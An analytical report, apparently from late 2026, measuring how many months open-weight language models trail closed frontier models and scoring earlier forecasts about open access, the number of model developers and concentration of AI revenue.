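| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 months | Epoch AI's index |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2.3 months | Progress Index |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Progress Index |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.1 months | Progress Index |
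| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 5.7 months | Progress Index |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.1 months | Progress Index |

Most of the improvement had happened by the middle of 2024. For a few weeks that summer there was arguably no gap, since Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. The catch-up came later on another Artificial Analysis index, which *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses. On that index, the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

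The change in the gap since early 2025 is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and at four months for January to May 2026. This is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the second estimate is well within the first one's interval, and the first averages over levels of capability while the second averages over days.

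The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. It estimated the 2026 gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reached a conclusion more favourable to open models. They divide the history of language models into eras of scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). They argue that a closed lab starts each era with a breakthrough, other labs work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next breakthrough. They tested the leading models of each era on benchmarks from that era and found that open models took half as long to catch up each time.

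This halving rests on three eras, and the trend is uneven. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the latest era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 but six to match GPT-5.2. The 4.3-month example also used o1-preview, which DeepSeek-R1 matched on several individual benchmarks in January 2025. But on the SemiAnalysis combination of tests, R1 was still 12.1 points short, on a scale where the era's best result is 100. DeepSeek didn't close that gap until it updated R1 in May.

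### Government tests and cybersecurity

Two government bodies have run their own tests, partly because they worry about cyberattacks. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw it, so the lag between private and open models is also the time defenders have to prepare.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it did about as well as a closed model from almost seven months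 earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks.

AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the big jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two studies used different tests, so the difference may not mean that the lag grew. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were also about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

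In spring 2026, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to a model four months older.

These two open models show how much the answer depends on the measure. The lags below are in months.

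| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | More than 7 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, overall | About 8 | About 6 |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests probably matters most. Developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark, and benchmark questions can leak into the text a model learns from. Both raise the score without making the model equally better at other work. Closed developers also train this way, but open models lag further on private tests, which suggests that open developers rely on it more. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two closed models, given as percentages, illustrate the problem.

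| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

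Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, it was well behind even the older Opus 4.6. Leaked test questions cannot fully explain the difference, because GLM-5.2 was also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. The mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate the leading models, and when every model scores above 90%, one that is half a year behind can appear equal.

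Rankings based on people's preferences can favor open models even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) run by Arena, a company that compares models. Raschka puts the same model 95 days behind. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own combination of tests, yet they preferred Fable for daily work.

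The definition of a match also differs. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring, so a model that is probably a little worse still counts. If open models had to score strictly higher, Epoch AI's gap would be six months instead of four.

The stricter figure fits Epoch AI's other numbers better. The gap averaged eight points on its index in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so eight points is nearly seven months of progress.

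The date of measurement matters too. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. If the lag at release is L days and the next open leader arrives R days later, the average over that time is

L + R/2.

If the lag were 64 days at release and a new leader appeared every 100 days, the lag averaged over the calendar would be 114 days. Measuring the lag only at release therefore gives a lower figure.

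All these estimates measure from a closed model's public release, but its developer has had the model for longer. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, and they estimate the delay for Fable at 114 days at most. Measuring from when anyone first had a capability would make the gap several months longer, though by less than the full delay, because open developers also hold their models for a while before release. For someone who wants to use a model, the public release dates are the right ones.

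Hosting faults can make open models look worse than they are. To keep their questions private, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company that hosts the same weights, but that company may run the model with subtle faults. CAISI dealt with this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Zhipu's published scores, and it still found a large gap on PortBench. So hosting faults may explain part of the lag on private tests, but probably not most of it.

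Testers also try more closed models than open ones. The first model to pass a threshold often does so partly by luck, and closed models get more chances to be lucky, so they seem to reach thresholds slightly earlier than they really do.

Allowing for all this, the best open-weight models in late 2026 were probably two to six months behind on popular tests and six to ten months behind on new, private or difficult ones. The estimates disagree about whether the gap has widened or narrowed since early 2025, so I would not infer a trend from them.

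### What a lag in months hides

The same lag in months means a bigger difference in ability when progress is faster. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in its first estimate, in March 2025.

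If the horizon doubles every D months and open models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D).

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times as long | 2.2 times as long |
| 8 months | 2.2 times as long | 4.7 times as long |
| 14 months | 4 times as long | 15 times as long |

Open models were about 14 months behind GPT-4 in 2024. At the slower pace of progress, that lag meant private models could do tasks four times as long as open models could. At the faster pace, a lag of eight months means tasks 4.7 times as long, so the gap in ability would have grown slightly even though the lag fell by almost half. A lag of four months means tasks 2.2 times as long, so the gap would have shrunk. Whether the gap has grown since 2024 therefore depends on whether the public or the private tests are the better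 guide.

METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily worth twice as much. The pace at which models' time horizons grow is also uncertain. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are 4.4 months behind and that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, which would make closed models' horizons 1.74 times as long as open models'. At METR's newer pace, the same lag would make them 2.3 times as long.

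Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, faster than its figure for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR estimates that the leading models' horizons double every 3.6 months, and at that pace open models would slowly fall further behind.

### Whether data and computing power kept models apart

Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* predicted that computing power would keep the gap large. The difference in computing power stayed large, but the gap in ability shrank anyway. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training, while xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, more than 80 times as much. The two have nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index, 148.2 for Kimi and 147.4 for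 Grok. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Grok 4 would still have used far more computing power.

Kimi K2.5 had the advantage of coming six months later, when better training methods were known and its developers could learn from stronger models, including by distillation. The Stanford report mentioned distillation as a way to make smaller models that kept much of a large one's performance, but did not connect it with the size of the gap.

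Data has been more of an obstacle, though mainly to people who want to reproduce a model rather than use or adapt it. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

The bigger surprise was that companies made the leading open models. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists 18 key open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026, of which 11 are Chinese, five American and two French. All came from companies, and none from the volunteer groups named in the Stanford report. The report's reasoning about who could afford to train a strong model was mostly sound, but it did not anticipate that so many of those companies would give their models away. Another part of the report said that industry models trained on proprietary data were "unlikely to be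 released". Developers disclose too little about their data to score that forecast strictly, but the releases suggest it was wrong.

### Verdicts

Measured in months, the Stanford forecast failed, because the gap has fallen by more than half. Open developers were about two years behind GPT-3, while most estimates since mid-2024 put the gap between two and ten months. A gap of eight to ten months may still matter a great deal to a company choosing a model.

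The forecast held in part, judging by what open and closed models can do on the same day. The best open models are close to the best closed ones on popular benchmarks, but GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private coding test. A lag of four to eight months also means that closed models can complete tasks roughly two to five times as long as open models can.

The forecast also held in part when measured by what customers will pay for. Closed labs still take most of the revenue. Interconnects attributes this to closed models repeatedly making new and more valuable tasks possible, which keeps open ones in "perpetual catch-up". But once an open model can do a task, the price falls steeply. On AISI's simulated network, a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got about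 as far on that network as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its much lower price is not directly comparable.

If "open to the community" meant models that volunteers and non-profit groups train themselves, the forecast held. The Allen Institute's Olmo models are impressive for their size, but no volunteer or non-profit group has trained a model that comes close to the frontier.

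The authors deserve little extra credit where they were right, because "remain large" was itself a forecast of no change.

Dickson's broader claim that concentration was inevitable proved wrong for access. Small labs and independent researchers can now download models much stronger than GPT-3, and hosting companies will run the models for them, so they do not need a $400,000 machine. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026.

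His two specific forecasts did better. The use of ready-made APIs grew enormously, as he predicted. His forecast that labs would need big technology companies as partners held for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for DeepSeek, which reached the frontier with its parent company's money and chips.

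## Forecasts that many developers would have large models, 2021 to 2023

After GPT-3, other people expected many organisations to build similar models. They agreed that these models were expensive to train. But OpenAI had published the method, plenty of organisations had the money, and computing was getting cheaper.

### The case for many developers

EleutherAI, the volunteer group that made GPT-J, began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to copy GPT-3 in the open. It published a large collection of training text at the end of that year and its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in early 2022. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told the US Senate that each of three EleutherAI models was the world's largest open-source language model when it came out.

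EleutherAI argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that researchers cannot work out what happens inside a model they do not have, and that public release was the only way for academics with little money to get one. It also argued that keeping models private would not stop disinformation, because troll farms and recommendation systems already did similar harm cheaply. It compared language models with Photoshop, which nobody had banned.

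The group's remaining argument was a forecast that others would build such models anyway. OpenAI's paper had shown how simple the method was, so "the only secret was that it was possible". If the scaling laws held, the group wrote, "there is very little one can do to prevent well funded actors" from building the same thing. OpenAI itself had put its lead over imitators at about six months at best. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, called the spread of such models "part of an inevitable trend". But the group would not publish a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what that model might do.

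By late 2021 several companies had built their own versions of GPT-3. In Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford, counted about half a dozen new models as big as GPT-3 or bigger, including one from Nvidia and Microsoft with 530 billion parameters. He expected more and larger models in the coming years. His forecast covered the number of developers but not access to the models, none of which was public when he wrote. He worried that mainly rich corporations could build them.

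In August 2022 the London start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a strong model that turns written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, still had a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped five weeks later. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the training cost of Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and the model ran on a gaming PC. The release gets no verdict because it was not a forecast. It was also a limited precedent for language models, since GPT-3 had cost at least seven times as much to train and was far too big for a single graphics card.

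Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the Google Brain research team, asked in *Who Will Control Cutting-Edge Language Models?* whether users would have to choose from a handful of companies or from a large number. He answered, "I believe that users will have access to models from many companies." His letter appeared in the newsletter issue *ChatGPT Backlash, Face Recognition to Settle Scores, Deepfakes Versus Customer Service*, dated 11 January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out.

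Ng gave three reasons. Open models such as BLOOM were improving, researchers were finding ways to train and run models with less computing, and systematic comparisons would help customers choose on cost as well as quality. He had also watched the giant systems he used at Google and Stanford become obsolete, and wrote that "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". This is a good argument about a fixed level of capability, but it has less force for the frontier, because those with the newest supercomputers keep buying newer ones.

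### Counting developers

Epoch AI keeps lists of models by training compute. Its lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", and a US export rule used 10²⁶.

| Date | Models above 10²³ | Developers with a model above 10²⁵ | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
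| End of 2020 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2022 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 81 (March 2024) | 3 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 127 (October) | 11 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | At least 324 | 12 | 2 |

The first column counts models because Epoch AI's published totals at that level do not give the number of developers. The figures for 2020, 2022 and 2024 come from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It includes models that probably pass the threshold but whose developers have not confirmed it, so the final jump looks bigger than it was. The early years are also uncertain. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gives both 11 and two for 2020.

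Large models have spread to new countries much more slowly. Rahman and colleagues found that organisations in 18 countries had trained the 81 models, including 43 from the United States and 19 from China. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), updated in August 2026, lists 19 countries and Hong Kong. The two sources may treat international collaborations differently, but most of the models added between the two counts seem to have come from countries that already had one.

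In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models over 10²⁵ FLOP, made by 12 developers from the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. OpenAI, Inflection and Google released their first such models in 2023. Zhipu, Mistral, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta, xAI, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco followed in 2024, and Huawei in 2025. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* gives many of these release dates.

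These 12 are a rough guide to which developers matter. Inflection, Aramco and Huawei passed the threshold by 10% or less, and Inflection's leaders left for Microsoft in 2024. Epoch AI could not rule out that 22 other models had also passed it. Its compute estimates based on test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. More importantly, the list omits Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. As training methods improve, a compute threshold misses more and more of the developers with capable models.

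By mid-2025, only xAI had clearly passed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, with Grok 3 in February. Epoch AI thought Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would pass the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

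Fixed thresholds exaggerate the growth, because the largest runs keep growing too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also looks at models that use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and forecasts 14 to 16 of them a year from 2025 to 2028. In 2024, 11 developers released 17 of the models on Epoch AI's list, or about 1.5 each. At that rate, 14 to 16 models would come from nine or ten developers.

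That fits the ten or so leading developers of 2026, though that number could fall. In Epoch AI's low scenario, one or two developers keep up the spending, and only three models a year come near the size of the largest training run.

### Why a company gives its model away

Having many developers does not by itself give anyone access to a model. Ng's first reason, that open models were improving, depended on someone continuing to publish them.

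By the time a developer decides whether to publish, it has already paid for the training. Publishing then makes sense if

C > S,

where S is the profit it could make from selling access to the model and C is everything it gains by giving the model away. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company has a middling model. It could earn $100 million by selling access, but if it publishes the model, customers will rent $300 million worth of extra computing, at a profit of $150 million. It should publish. If its next model is the best in the world and could earn $3 billion, it should keep that one closed.

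The gains in C have several sources. Nvidia and Amazon sell what people need to run a model, so a free model can bring them business. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave another reason in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way.

Publishing also helps with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work, and that openness made a company attractive. Developers also benefit from outsiders' improvements. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) describes researchers in both the United States and China experimenting on Llama while it was the best open model, and on Qwen since.

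A challenger can use a free model to undercut the leaders and win customers who would not otherwise consider it. For example, a Western bank that would never send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on an American cloud. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that Chinese labs need to be seen keeping up with the frontier, because investors and users watch for that.

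Governments have their own motives for backing open models. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi produced Falcon-180B, which used more compute than any other downloadable model on Rahman and colleagues' 2024 list. Lambert expects other wealthy countries to turn to open models as the only practical way to get a foothold in AI.

Developers that are behind have the strongest reason to publish because their S is small, and those that catch up have a reason to stop. Over time, C must also cover the full cost of training the next model, or investors have to make up the difference. Interconnects describes the supply of open models as "fully dictated by economics".

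### Who has published the leading models

Meta meant the first Llama, in February 2023, only for researchers who applied, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that allowed most commercial use. Since then the main suppliers have been these:

| Developer | Country | Open-weight releases | Other sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Llama, 2023 to 2025 | Advertising |
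| Mistral | France | From Mistral 7B (September 2023) to Large 4 (October 2026) | Business customers, investors |
| Alibaba | China | Most Qwen models, from 2023 | Online shopping, cloud computing |
| DeepSeek | China | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025), V4 Pro (April 2026) | Its parent's hedge fund |
| Moonshot | China | From Kimi K2 (July 2025) to K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Subscriptions, investors |
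| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | From GLM-4.5 (July 2025) to GLM-5.3 (2026) | Business customers, investors |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Closed models, investors |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo (December 2026) | Online shopping, cloud computing |

Meta led until late 2024, when DeepSeek took over. During 2026 the lead moved between Chinese labs. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that every open model to draw wide attention in the previous 12 months had come from China.

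American companies have released open weights for various reasons. OpenAI had published no language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Days after R1 came out, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and gpt-oss followed just over six months later. It was well short of OpenAI's best model, as the inequality would predict. Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Interconnects also names Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron and the models of the start-up Arcee, and expects the United States to start regaining ground in the use of open models in early 2027.

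### Reversals and limits

Meta's retreat from open release is the clearest reversal. In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg had pointed out that selling access to models was not Meta's business. In July 2025, as Meta was spending heavily on a new research team, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, was still in training when Epoch AI compiled its mid-2025 list, months after Meta had announced the model.

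Alibaba has been selective for longer, and is an example of the C and S calculation within a single company. It publishes many Qwen models but kept the strongest ones, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, to itself in 2025. In November 2026 it did the same with Qwen4-Max, which it claimed rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

Stability AI, which had done much for open image models, ran into financial trouble, and Mostaque resigned in March 2024. Its next main model, Stable Diffusion 3, required commercial users to pay for a licence, though Stability soon waived the fee for small firms. Several of the original researchers founded Black Forest Labs, which offered the best version of its first model only through an API.

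Some language model licences have become more restrictive and others more permissive. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and Mistral published Large 2 in 2024 for research and other non-commercial use only. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and OpenAI chose a similarly permissive licence for gpt-oss.

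Governments could restrict supply more than licences do. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A lab might still need an export licence to publish a new model, so officials could delay or refuse a release that today depends only on the lab.

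*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three main US bills on frontier AI would each let the government block dangerous models, and that one would require approval before release. None is law. Interconnects expects calls to ban some open models to continue but thinks a ban would not work, because another country could afford to train a strong model a little behind the frontier and publish it.

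Open-weight labs may run out of money before governments act. In mid-2026 Interconnects forecast that Chinese open-weight labs would have trouble raising funds as soon as the end of the year, and that their models would fall behind three to nine months later. Moonshot's reported valuation of $50 billion in October does not suggest trouble raising funds, though the fall in AI shares since then could change that.

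The main weakness is that so many of the suppliers are in one country. Suppose five developers publish strong models and each has a 30% chance of stopping within two years. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose that four of them are in the same country, and there is a 10% chance that its government stops all four. The chance of losing all five becomes

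0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 3.2%,

about 13 times as high. The numbers are invented, but any shock that hits all the Chinese labs, including a funding slump, would have the same effect.

### Verdicts

The forecast that many developers would have large models was right for models of GPT-3's size. Five models had been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2020 and more than 300 by mid-2025, so a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. Kurenkov's forecast and EleutherAI's claim about well-funded organisations were both right. EleutherAI went too far in adding that if volunteers could build such a model, "just about anyone can", since its own largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

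Ng correctly forecast that users would be able to choose models from many companies. He was only partly right about the cutting-edge models in his title, because three companies make the strongest ones. He still deserves credit, since OpenAI was alone at the frontier for much of 2023 and about ten developers are now close to the frontier.

The supply of open weights has been reliable so far and no longer depends on one company. EleutherAI and Meta each lost the lead in open models, and other developers took over. Nobody can withdraw models already downloaded, so access at today's level is secure. Future access to near-frontier models is less secure because it depends on developers that have reasons to stop publishing weights if they catch up, and because most of the leading open-weight developers answer to the same government.

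## Sam Altman's small handful of models, 2022

In August 2022 Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a Greylock event. Hoffman asked how anyone could build a lasting business on models that every competitor could reach through the same API. Altman expected "a small handful of fundamental large models" that other people would build on, according to Hoffman's *AI for the Next Era*, the transcript that Greylock published in September. He was sceptical of all the start-ups that were training their own models and did not think that would "keep going". He expected new start-ups to take a very large existing model instead and tune it for a purpose such as medicine, using a computer or being a friend. He thought data from their customers would keep improving the tuned version, and that a lot of value would arise in this "middle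 layer".

Altman stood to gain if people believed him, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and a start-up that gave up training its own model might become a customer instead of a rival. Hoffman had interests on both sides. In *Fireside chat with Reid Hoffman on AI, Big Tech, & Society*, Gil introduces him as an early funder of OpenAI who had sat on its board and Microsoft's. But he had also co-founded Inflection a few months before the interview, and Greylock was the first investor in Adept. Both start-ups trained their own models.

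Altman made three forecasts in his reply, about the number of large models that others build on, the start-ups that train models, and the companies that adapt them. He gave no dates or numbers, but he said what he thought would happen, so all three can be scored. Here, "a small handful" means five or fewer.

### How OpenAI lost the lead in sales

OpenAI had little competition in 2022. Du estimates that in early 2023 OpenAI had 65% of the market for running language models, and that the four largest suppliers had about 95%. The Information put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $1.6 billion at the end of 2023. The investment firm InterCapital put Anthropic's at about $87 million in January 2024.

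Anthropic's figures are now more reliable than OpenAI's, because Anthropic had to publish them before listing its shares. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the company's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.731 billion, $11.555 billion and $16.956 billion. OpenAI publishes no accounts. Its reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion comes from an unnamed person familiar with the figures, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

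The same article gives OpenAI's growth over the quarter and over the year, so revenue for earlier quarters can be calculated. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) does the same for Anthropic, whose revenue had grown more than elevenfold in a year. The last column is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for a market containing only these two companies.

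| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Two-company HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | About $3.5 billion | About $1.5 billion | 5,800 |
| April to June 2026 | About $6.8 billion | $11.6 billion | 5,300 |
| July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | 5,300 |

The index hardly changed even though the two companies swapped places. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted that sales would stay concentrated but been badly wrong about which companies would get them.

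Some of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from accounting. Patience (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic reports gross sales, including the part its partners keep, which inflates its revenue compared with companies that report net. If counting OpenAI's sales the same way raised its third-quarter revenue to $14 billion, Anthropic would still be ahead, and the two-company HHI would be about 5,050.

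The companies also lead in different markets. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, by InterCapital's figures, while OpenAI earns most of its money from consumers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. The data come from Ramp, which issues company payment cards and sees only what its own clients buy.

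OpenAI's main rival among consumers is Google, whose Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once in the month, so OpenAI's lead is larger than the difference between the two figures.

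Anthropic's position is strong but not settled. It had 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). But its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of its revenue (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*), so Anthropic has to win its customers again about twice a year. Its growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, slightly below OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'.

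### How the market's definition changes the index

The index of 5,300 is for a market of only two companies. The real index must be lower because other companies also sell models, but how much lower is unclear.

China's six leading AI firms are the easiest to add. Epoch AI estimates their total AI revenue at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, which would be $2.7 billion for the quarter. If the six split it equally, the HHI falls to about 4,420.

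Google is harder, because it does not report what its models earn. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue as $30.71 billion, but that includes storage, databases and the computing that Anthropic rents from Google. It also leaves out Gemini subscriptions. The true figure can be treated as an unknown, G. Let S be the combined revenue of the other eight companies, $29.7 billion, and let Q be the sum of the squares of their revenues, which is 388.7 when revenue is in billions. Then

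HHI = 10,000 × (Q + G²) / (S + G)².

As G rises from zero, the index falls until G = Q/S, or $13.1 billion, because another large seller spreads the market out. Above that it rises again, because Google starts to dominate. The index for these nine companies is therefore at least about 3,070, whatever Google earns from its models.

The calculation still leaves out xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others. The index would fall to 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration, only if these companies together had about $13 billion of sales in the quarter and no single company took much of it. That is more than OpenAI's revenue, and nothing suggests that small sellers earn so much.

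| Market | HHI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 5,330 |
| The same, plus six Chinese firms | 4,420 |
| The same, plus Google at an assumed $5 billion | 3,450 |
| The same, with Google at $13.1 billion (the minimum) | 3,070 |
| The same, with all of Google Cloud's revenue | 3,660 |
| Running language models, first quarter of 2026 (Du) | 2,086 |
| Coding tools for businesses, 2026 | At least 2,920 |

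Du's index is lower than any of the revenue figures. OpenAI's share in Du's data had fallen to 34% by early 2026, and DeepSeek's had risen from zero to 13% within 18 months, but the top four still had 81%.

In the narrower market for business coding tools, PitchBook (2026), which does research for investors, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Code has a 54% share. That share alone adds 2,916 to the index. Estimates of this kind deserve less trust than company accounts, since investors often own stakes in the companies they rank.

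Cen and colleagues got a far lower index by counting business relationships instead of sales, but they acknowledge that weighting their network by revenue would probably show more concentration.

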